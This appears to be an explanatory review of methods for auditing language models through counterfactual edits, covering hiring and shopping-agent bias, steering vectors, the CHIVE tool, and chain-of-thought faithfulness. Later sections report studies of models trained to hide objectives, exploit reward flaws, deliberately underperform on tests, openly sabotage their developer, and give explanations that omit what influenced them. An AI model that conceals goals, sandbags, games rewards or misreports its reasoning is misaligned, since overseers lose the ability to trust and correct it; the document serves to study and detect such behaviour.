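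In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of hidden variation in résumé summaries, which a recruiter or another model might read instead of the résumé. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from the US government's descriptions of occupations and gave each one eight names, for men and women in four racial groups. Four models then wrote nearly a million summaries for real job postings. Each summary had three sentences describing the candidate's experience and a fourth assessing their fit for the job.

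Average length differed by less than one token between the eight groups, and average sentiment differed by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences stayed accurate whatever the name.

The fourth sentence varied more. Nghiem and colleagues used a classifier to score its agency, meaning how far it presents the candidate as acting on their own initiative. When one résumé for a chief executive's job carried an Asian woman's name, Llama 3.1 8B wrote of "the ability to direct staff", and the sentence scored 0.08. When the same résumé carried a Black man's name, the model wrote of "staff management" and "fiscal accountability", and the sentence scored 0.90.

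The researchers reran each prompt with a different random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) and counted a difference as unusually large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between reruns. Changing the name produced more of these large differences than changing the seed did in the three open models, but hardly more in GPT-4o-mini. The large differences went in both directions, so they did not show in the averages.

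Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score each candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10. They used Gemma's summaries, whose fourth sentences had varied the most, so the figures below are for an unfavourable case. A "different decision" means that only one of two names received a score of 6 or higher.

| Judge | Text the judge read | Candidates whose scores differed by 2 or more across the eight names | Pairs of names with different decisions |
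|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence only | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The whole summary was about as stable as the résumé, so the problem would mainly affect a recruiter who reads only the assessment in the fourth sentence. Even there, the name may not be the main cause. In 72–88% of the cases where changing the name made a large difference to the assessment, changing only the random seed did too, so most of these assessments were unstable whatever the name.

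Two names from different racial groups produced large differences more often than two from the same group, which is some evidence that race matters beyond this instability. But the man and the woman in each racial group had the same surname, so comparisons within a group changed only the first name, while comparisons between groups changed both names. The larger edit alone might explain the result. Pairs of White-coded names with different surnames would be a fairer control.

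### Changing several details at once

A résumé audit changes one detail, but someone choosing a product weighs several, such as its price, its rating and a "best seller" badge. Testing each one separately is slow and can't show how they interact. The experimenter can instead randomise each detail independently on every product page.

Suppose an agent has to choose between an emergency light for the lift and a fixed rival product. These invented figures show how often it chooses the light, out of 100 responses per cell.

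| | No badge | Badge |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 4.2 | 20% | 50% |
| Rated 4.6 | 70% | 80% |

The average marginal effect of a detail is the change it makes to the chance of being chosen, averaged over all the combinations of the other details. If $B$ is the set of those combinations and each is equally common,

$$\text{AME}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\bigl[P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{detail present},b)-P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{detail absent},b)\bigr]$$

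The estimated effect of the higher rating is the average of 70 − 20 and 80 − 50, or 40 percentage points. The estimated effect of the badge is the average of 50 − 20 and 80 − 70, or 20 points. Both estimates use all 400 responses. Testing the two details separately with the same precision would take 600 responses, even with a shared baseline.

Independence matters because details tend to occur together on real websites. If 90% of the lights with a badge had the higher rating but only 10% of those without one did, the agent would choose lights with a badge 77% of the time and lights without one 25% of the time. Most of that 52-point gap would come from the rating. Independent coin tosses give both groups the same mix of ratings, so the difference in how often the agent chooses them is the badge's own effect of 20 points.

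An average can still hide an interaction. Here the badge adds 30 points to the lower-rated light but only 10 to the higher-rated one. A badge that seems weak in one experiment could be much stronger in another where the ratings are worse.

### What shopping agents respond to

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models as shopping agents, which browse a website and buy on a user's behalf. Each agent started with two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in the cart. Software changed the pages before the agent saw them, for example by adding a nudge, a line meant to influence the choice. The ten nudges included "This product is a best seller!", a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". The experiments covered more than 80,000 trials.

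The researchers also gave 30 people 50 of the same choices each. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, and an asterisk marks statistically significant effects. For the "all equal" column, the researchers used pairs with the same rating and edited the pages to give both products the same price.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, all equal | Seen first |
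|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.2* | 12.4 | 8.5* | 38.5* | 11.1 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8* | 24.5* | 13.4* | 53.3* | 16.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8* | 33.8* | 31.2* | 55.8* | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7* | 32.5* | 37.2* | 55.9* | −9.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 88.8* |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9* | n/a | 4.0 |

The nudge effects come from a true experiment, because the researchers chose which product carried the nudge. In the main experiment, the effects of ratings and price instead come from differences that already existed between the products. A higher-rated pair of headphones may also have a better description, so the 81.2 points for o4-mini could include the effect of other advantages that go with a high rating.

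For price, a check by Cherep and colleagues largely rules this out. When they made the prices on the pages equal, the products that had been cheaper lost their advantage in every model. Among pairs with equal ratings, Llama 4 Maverick had favoured the cheaper product by 93.2 points. With equal prices, that fell to −4.6, which is not significant. The agents were evidently responding to the price itself. The matching test for ratings would be to swap the two products' ratings.

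Nudges had more influence when the products were otherwise equal, as the badge did in the invented example. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the agents follow a rough order of priority, usually choosing by rating, then by price if the ratings are equal, and then by the nudge if the prices are equal too. The size of a difference mattered little, and even doubling one product's price had only a modest further effect.

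This makes the large percentages easier to misread. An agent that always breaks a near-tie in favour of the higher rating would show an effect of close to 100 percentage points, even if it would choose a lower-rated product to save a few pence. The ratings in the main experiment differed by at most 10 points out of 100, and the user had expressed no preferences, so picking the slightly better-rated product was reasonable.

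Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are often three to ten or more times as susceptible as people, but averaging may explain part of the difference. The human figure averages over 30 people with different tastes, and if half of them prefer the cheaper product and half distrust it, the average effect of price is zero. Each row for a model describes one decision-maker choosing repeatedly. Calculating a separate effect for each person would show whether individuals are as consistent as the models, though 50 choices per person would give only rough estimates.

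Some of the nudges also contain useful information. Free shipping saves money, and a product that can't be returned is a worse purchase. The Wirecutter line had the largest effect, and a shopper who trusts that site would want an agent to notice it. In a test with six of the models, telling the agents that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of such nudges.

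*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) offers a better measure of how much a nudge is worth to an agent. It raises the price of the nudged product until the agent chooses it only half the time. That price increase is the nudge's price-equivalent. In an invented example, two agents both choose a product with a "best seller" badge 95% of the time at equal prices. If one falls to half when the product costs 2% more and the other only at 30% more, the badge influences the second agent far more, though the equal-price test gives both the same score. An agent that ignores prices would also have a huge price-equivalent, so the study measures price sensitivity separately and advises against ranking models on the price-equivalent alone.

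The study covers seven models and 113,472 trials. It confirms that choice rates at equal prices miss real differences between agents. Because it changes the method, however, it doesn't directly test whether newer agents are harder to sway than those of 2025.

### The order of the options

GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought the first product it looked at. Because this preference decided almost every choice, the effects of ratings, price and nudges were all close to zero, and the small effect of nudges doesn't show that the model is resistant to them.

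Order also had more influence when the products were otherwise equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no order effect in the main experiment, but with equal ratings and prices it favoured the product shown second by 47.4 points, nearly as large as its nudge effect of 55.8 points in the same experiment. An experimenter who always put the nudge on the second product would have attributed both effects to the nudge.

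The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results, as *A Cue's Hidden Price* does. Counterbalancing stops order from favouring either product overall, but it can't recover a preference that order has overwhelmed. A model that always picks the first option will choose each product half the time, as will a model that picks at random. It therefore helps to report how often reversing the order changes which product the model picks.

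*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found the same problem in hiring, testing four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. When a model had to choose between two résumés, their order significantly affected its choice, while names had little or no effect. The paper also cites Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which order preferences and ties rivalled the demographic effects it was studying. Gao and colleagues avoided order effects by showing the model one candidate at a time.

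### Realistic prompts and recognisable tests

A test can also miss an effect because the prompt is too simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés with different names and an instruction not to discriminate. With a plain prompt, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

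When the prompt included details from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White ones. The gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, as Gao and colleagues also found in most newer models. Gao's prompt contained no instruction about discrimination, so such an instruction can't be the only reason models favour these groups. Karvonen and Marks also removed the language about diversity taken from Meta's page, and the gaps remained about as large, so that language wasn't the cause.

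The gaps depended on the rest of the prompt in ways that were hard to predict. When the models had to reason before answering, the gap in the Meta setting disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Where gaps appeared, the reasoning contained no mention of race or gender.

The models may have recognised the plain prompt as a test of fairness and answered accordingly. A short prompt containing little besides a warning about discrimination does look like a test. But the main experiments did not measure whether the models recognised it as one, and at least one other explanation fits. A name can change a decision only if the candidate is close to the borderline. If a plain prompt leads a model to accept nearly everyone, few candidates are that close, and a stricter standard would put more of them near the borderline. That could explain why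 the gap returned when the prompt demanded the top 10%, though it is less clear why a description of company culture would have the same effect.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by varying the hiring standard and the prompt's apparent realism independently. Half of the prompts would set a high standard and half a low one. Within each half, some prompts would include realistic but irrelevant company details, and others an equally long passage that makes the exercise look artificial. If recognition causes the gap, realistic details should widen it even when the acceptance rate stays the same. If borderline candidates cause it, the gap should change with the acceptance rate, however realistic the prompt looks.

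Until someone runs such an experiment, a small gap on a plain prompt is weak evidence that a model treats candidates equally in practice. This also applies to the audit by Gao and colleagues, which used real job postings but didn't describe a company culture or limit how many candidates the model could accept.

### A bias visible only from inside?

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, argue that tests from outside can miss a bias altogether. Their method changes the model's internal activity instead of its input. It relies on a steering vector, a direction in that activity that corresponds to a concept such as gender. If $h$ is the activity at one layer of the model and $v$ is the steering vector, the steered activity is

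$$h'=h-\rho\,\hat v+\lambda v$$

Here $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. Subtracting $\rho\,\hat v$ removes the prompt's existing gender signal, and $\lambda$ sets how much is then added, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The sensitivity score is the slope of a line fitted to the results. It measures how much the outcome changes when $\lambda$ rises by one, so it is not on quite the same scale as a gap between two groups.

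In one test, four models judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. The outside tests either stated the applicant's gender or added a name that belongs almost exclusively to one gender. A negative figure means women were less likely than men to be judged bad risks.

| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered name | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
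| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

For Llama 3.1, stating the gender produced almost no gap, while steering produced a substantial one. Names produced a gap of 4.3 points. Because real applications contain names, this shows that stating the gender had missed a bias that matters in practice. An outside test could have found it with a different edit, since the word "female" apparently influenced the model less than a woman's name did. However, the gap shrank to 1.3 points when Cyberey and colleagues included names slightly less strongly associated with one gender. Names can also suggest age or social background, so some of the 4.3 points may not be due to gender.

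The results for race are much harder to interpret. In another task, the models decided whether to convict a defendant based only on something the defendant had said. The outside tests either used African American or mainstream White English, or stated the defendant's race. Cyberey and colleagues also made two steering vectors, one from examples of the two dialects and one from texts people wrote to express a racial identity. A positive figure means more convictions for Black defendants.

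| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering (dialect) | Steering (identity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul 7B | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

Saul, a model trained for legal work, is the most striking case for steering, which found a gap of 19.7 points where an outside test found 2.9. But when the prompt stated the defendant's race, an outside test also found a large effect in Saul, in the opposite direction. The same is true of the other three models. On this evidence, describing the defendant as "a Black man" in the prompt would make the models convict less often.

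Cyberey and colleagues take the disagreement between the outside tests as a sign that such tests are unreliable. They trust the steering results more because both vectors give the same direction for every model. But two internal measurements can agree and still fail to predict what the model does with real text. The dialect vector might also have captured informality as well as race, since some of its examples came from Twitter. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable, because many different vectors change a model's behaviour in indistinguishable ways. The drop from 19.7 to 4.6 for Saul shows how much the result can depend on which vector the auditor uses, though these two came from different layers and had different scales.

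Karvonen and Marks avoided part of this problem by starting with gaps already visible in the models' decisions, then neutralising the internal directions for race and gender. Every gap fell below 2.5 points. Neutralising a direction can show that it contributes to a bias the model already displays, whereas pushing the model's activity along it may create a state that no real prompt would produce. The directions came from simple examples with names, but neutralising them also reduced a gap that appeared when a résumé mentioned a historically Black college instead, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

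For credit scoring, steering pointed to a bias that the simplest black-box test had missed and a better one confirmed. For the court task, no ordinary text has yet produced the effect that steering predicts. To look for such text, an auditor could collect real statements by defendants, measure how strongly each one activates the race direction, and check whether conviction rates rise with that activation among equally incriminating statements. A rise would mean that the bias could affect real defendants. Without one, there would be little reason to expect the 19.7-point effect in ordinary use, even though steering can produce it.

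## Automated prompt edits and models with planted behaviours

The experiments described so far each tested a suspected influence, such as the effect of a name on a hiring decision or of a badge on a shopping agent's choice. They could not find an influence that nobody had thought to test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automate the search with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), in which one language model looks for odd behaviour in another and then edits the prompt to find the cause. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also traces a feature of the output back to the prompt, but its method requires an existing classifier for that feature, whereas CHIVE itself chooses which behaviour to investigate.

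### How the search works

CHIVE first collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and chatbots. An investigator model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. CHIVE investigates a behaviour if it is rated at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of the responses. The investigator then writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.

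Next, the investigator makes 5 to 15 edits. After each one, CHIVE collects a new batch of responses, and a different model answers the yes-or-no question for each response. The question stays the same, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour to suit the results. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. The judge is a fresh run of the same model as the investigator, so the two may share blind spots.

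### Two misleading names

In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script included a function called randomNum, which picks a random whole number:

$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max},\text{min})=\lfloor r\times\text{max}\rfloor+\text{min},\qquad 0\le r<1$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first term can be anything from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma usually worked through these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

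| Names of the two parameters | Other change | Responses with the error |
|---|---|---|
| max, min | None (original prompt) | 87% |
| upper, lower | None | 57% |
| range, offset | None | 20% |
| a, min | None | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | None | 10% |
| max, offset | None | 7% |
| a, b | None | 3% |
| max, min | Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| max, min | Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
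| max, min | Request to find bugs | 43% |

Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 responses to 1. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in 100 billion experiments, so the fact that CHIVE tries many edits can't explain it. The intermediate result for "upper" and "lower" also supports the explanation that names suggesting a range mislead Gemma.

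Most of the error occurs only when both names are present. The interaction formula used earlier for duplicate lines gives 87 − 17 − 7 + 3 = 66 percentage points. Replacing one name at a time would have attributed 70 points to "max" and 80 to "min", which together far exceed the whole error.

The investigator's write-up overstates two points. It treats every response without the error as correct, but responses that didn't mention the range also got a "no" on the yes-or-no question, so some of the improvement could come from Gemma leaving the range out. The write-up also lists the request to find bugs under refuted hypotheses, although that request halved the error rate. The result is evidence only against the idea that Gemma had noticed the problem and kept quiet to seem helpful.

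### One phrase in a comedy

In another case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. CHIVE traced the change to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". Replacing it with "I love being accepted" kept the story a comedy. Both phrases express strong feeling, so emotional intensity alone probably isn't the cause. "Hooked" also suggests addiction, which fits a story of decline.

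A single line in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, can have a similar effect. One model invented a file name when it used a tool because its system prompt required it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. These two examples may be clearer than most because Karvonen and colleagues picked them by hand.

### Which edits count

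Karvonen and colleagues do not treat the written explanations as established, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They rely on the measured effects of the edits. From each investigation, they take up to four claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour. If $p_0$ is the rate of the behaviour with the original prompt and $p_1$ is the rate after the edit, then

$$\text{the claim is }\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } |p_1-p_0|\ge 0.50\\ \text{false} & \text{if } |p_1-p_0|\le 0.15\end{cases}$$

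They discard anything in between, such as the 44-point effect of asking Gemma to find bugs.

The gap between the thresholds protects the labels from sampling noise. If an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, 30 responses per version would show a 50-point shift by chance less than once in 5,000 tries. The "false" labels are less secure. If an edit lowered the true rate from 60% to 30%, the measured shift would still be 15 points or less about one time in nine.

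The thresholds also exclude from investigation any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses, so CHIVE would miss a dangerous behaviour that occurred in 1% of them.

Three filters then remove claims that would make poor test questions. The first drops claims about behaviour without a concrete cause. For example, the name a model gives a story character can change from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. The second keeps a claim only if the behaviour changes in the same way when an agent recreates the edit from a short description of its purpose. The third drops claims based on edits that changed more than one thing. For Gemma, the first filter and a step to balance true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,637, and the other two filters reduced these to 1,294.

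Unlike the medical tests by Yang and colleagues, CHIVE does not pair each edit with a control edit of the same size. Repeating an edit in different words partly compensates, because an effect that depended on the exact wording would often disappear. The edits that made no difference also help, because they show that not every edit changes the behaviour.

An investigation for the evaluation data costs about $1.90: $0.96 for the edits and their analysis, $0.75 for the judge and $0.20 for the initial screening. A cheaper version, with 10 responses per edit, costs about $0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of generating responses from the model under study, which Karvonen and colleagues ran on their own servers. An outside tester would also have to pay for those responses, including 141,420 before the first edit (30 for each of the 4,714 starting prompts).

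### Do tools that read internals help?

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into labelled features, an activation oracle answers questions about it, and a natural-language autoencoder describes it in words. A predictor model read the original conversation and one proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also query one of the tools up to five times.

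The table shows how often each predictor would rank a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

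No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools lowered Gemini's considerably. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did switching the model under study to Qwen3-8B.

The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. Among 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause for only three. Its output was sometimes misleading. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default removed the behaviour. The autoencoder described Gemma as producing examples of famous streamers, and because xQc is one, the predictor incorrectly ruled out the default as a cause.

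These results don't show that reading a model's internals is useless. Anyone who can prompt the model can run an edit to see its effect, so they don't need a tool to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues chose this task because they could check the answers. They also barred the predictors from changing the model's internal activity, so the results don't cover steering.

The tools might be more useful where a suitable edit is hard to make. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the work, one of the researchers gives the example of a model that avoids causing harm only because it has recognised a test. To check this from outside, an experimenter would need a scenario that looks real and gives the model a chance to do serious harm. The hiring experiments faced a milder form of the same problem, because a plain prompt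 may have looked like a fairness test.

The result does weaken the use of these tools to infer what caused a model's behaviour. Anthropic, where three of the four researchers work, often uses the tools in published safety assessments of its models. If a tool indicates that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission, this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it thought otherwise, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as only suggestive and, ideally, testing them with an intervention.

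Another argument for the tools is that they can suggest causes for an experimenter to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a tool had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the first three guesses included the right cause in at least 60% of attempts. However, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

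### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

The claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, using about 37,000 and 40,000 examples respectively. Both models became substantially better at predicting the effects of edits from investigations outside the training data, including edits to conversations from a different source, Petri, an automated tool that puts models through simulated scenarios. They also improved on experiments with a hint planted in the prompt, although their training data included no such experiments.

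After training, the two models predicted their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without the training. They also showed no sign of special knowledge about themselves. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The training therefore probably taught general patterns in how Qwen responds to edits.

The models were trained to write full explanations. These helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

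### Searching for a planted behaviour

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's odd behaviours, so researchers can't tell how many CHIVE misses. They can avoid this problem by training a hidden tendency into a model and checking whether investigators find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two exercises of this kind with human teams. In one, by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses in training. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. This behaviour may be especially hard to detect from outside, because a low score looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or fails on purpose.

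Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained every copy to conceal its behaviour, using one of two methods. Applying all four combinations of training to each behaviour produced 56 models.

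In each run, the investigator questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each model had 16 runs with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the model | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of three other black-box tools | 34.5–35.0% |
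| Chat and one of the same three tools, with another model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and a steering tool intended to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed internals helped only with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the average by 3.5 to 3.8 points for models with the stronger concealment training.

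The planted behaviour also affected which tools worked. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with each of two improved black-box tools. For the models that praised Anthropic researchers, one improved black-box tool raised success to 14 or 15 of 16 runs, while no tool that used the models' internals helped.

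This comparison does not settle whether inputs and outputs are more informative than internals. The black-box tools beat ordinary chat only when another model wrote varied prompts for them. The three tools that only read internals used a fixed set of 50 generic prompts, so better prompts might have improved their results too. Some black-box tools also require more control over the input format than a normal chat service provides. An outside auditor without that control might do little better than the 35.5% for ordinary chat.

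The investigator sometimes misinterpreted relevant evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. An experimenter could tell the two behaviours apart by keeping the user's request the same and changing only the number of earlier turns.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found black-box methods more effective than tools that read a model's internals. They trained three families of models to use a secret but deny knowing it. The secret was a particular word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. The best black-box methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender, but no method worked well when investigators asked directly about the word. The task was easier than in *AuditBench*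 because the automated auditor knew what kind of secret to look for.

A behaviour that the model doesn't conceal should be easier still to detect. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

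### Do planted results carry over to natural behaviour?

Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave traces that a natural behaviour would not. For an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three model families without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' internal activity towards the secret and made the secret word unrealistically easy to read from that activity. They later added at least ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

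In *AuditBench*, the same 14 behaviours were much harder to find after some kinds of training. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest, and no one knows which combination most resembles the way unwanted behaviour arises in practice. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator knew there was something to find, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm about an ordinary model.

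Karvonen and colleagues think the difference between planted and natural behaviour explains why tools that had helped in earlier exercises failed in theirs. A planted behaviour can appear in a model's internal activity as a topic unrelated to the prompt, which makes it stand out. In a natural case such as randomNum, the cause is already in the prompt, so a tool that detects it adds little.

This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed. The *AuditBench* investigator had to find an unknown behaviour, whereas the CHIVE predictors already knew the behaviour and had to judge its cause. A tool could help with the first task but not the second, even on the same model. In an example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an automated investigator used a model's internals to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this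 by testing the model's responses.

Neither CHIVE nor the planted exercises test behaviour that is both natural and concealed, which may be the most important kind to detect. Most of the behaviours CHIVE found are simple mistakes or odd choices that no one trained the models to hide, and the planted behaviours, though concealed, are artificial.

Researchers could at least separate the effect of a behaviour's origin from the effect of the task type by giving the CHIVE task to the *AuditBench* models. Predictors would judge, with and without the tools, which edits stop a planted behaviour, then do the same for natural behaviours in the original Llama 3.3. If the tools helped only with planted behaviours, success in exercises that use such behaviours would be weak evidence that the tools work on ordinary models. If they helped with neither, the task type would be the more likely reason for their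 failure in the CHIVE tests.

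## Whether models can report what influenced them

If models could reliably report what influenced their output, few of the experiments described so far would be necessary. Models' ratings of which facts matter only partly matched what they kept in their own summaries, which gives some reason to doubt that they can. An experimenter can check a self-report by first editing the input to measure an influence, then looking for that influence in the model's explanation.

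### Adding a hint

The best-known early test of whether models report what influenced them is in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option. If the answer moves to that option, the hint probably changed it, and an accurate explanation should mention the hint. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the hints in that study significantly shifted the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

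*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) used hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", the user's own opinion and a fake answer key. One set of six hints changed 35% of the answers that gpt-oss-120b gave to a broad set of exam questions. Each question had only two options, so any change of answer was either towards the hint or away from it. With four options, a model could also switch between two answers that the hint didn't suggest, which would be hard to interpret.

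Counting mentions alone would reward a model that blamed every answer on the hint. Suppose a hint changes 35 of 100 answers, and the explanations admit its influence in 7 of those cases but also claim it in 3 of the other 65. These invented figures give a recall (the share of real influences reported) of 20% and a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Hase and Potts combine the two rates in one score:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times(1-\text{false-alarm rate})}$$

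The score here is 0.44. A model that always blamed the hint would have perfect recall and a score of zero.

### Hints and reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write out extended working before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Chua and Evans found three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than comparable models without this training, meaning that their explanations better reflected what actually influenced their answers. But Chua and Evans tested only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user, on a single set of questions.

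Other results are less encouraging. *Lie to Me* also reports that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If the harmful hints pointed to wrong answers, R1 may have mentioned them because they conflicted with its own working. R1 could also have solved some puzzles without using the helpful hints, so it would have been accurate to leave those hints out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes other experiments in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote that they saw none.

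Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan experiment showed that explanations often omitted religion, also compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a version of the same size without the reasoning training. They found the same number of unmentioned influences on loan decisions in both models, but not the same influences. Reasoning training therefore seemed to change which factors went unmentioned without reducing their number.

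*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the model's answer. This is partly a dispute about what faithfulness requires. A model might rely on every step it writes and still leave out what led it to favour one answer. Such a chain of thought may be good enough for checking a proof, but not for learning which parts of the input mattered.

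### Comparing measured and stated influence

Hints test only influences that an experimenter has added. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead tested the influence of facts already in a question. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as the wealth of the people described, and rewrote the question with one concept removed or changed. The researchers then sampled 50 answers to each version, each with an explanation.

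Let $x$ be the original question and $x_{c'}$ the question after concept $C$ changes to the value $c'$. If $P(Y\mid x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers, the causal effect of the concept is

$$CE(C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'}D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c'})\,\Vert\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

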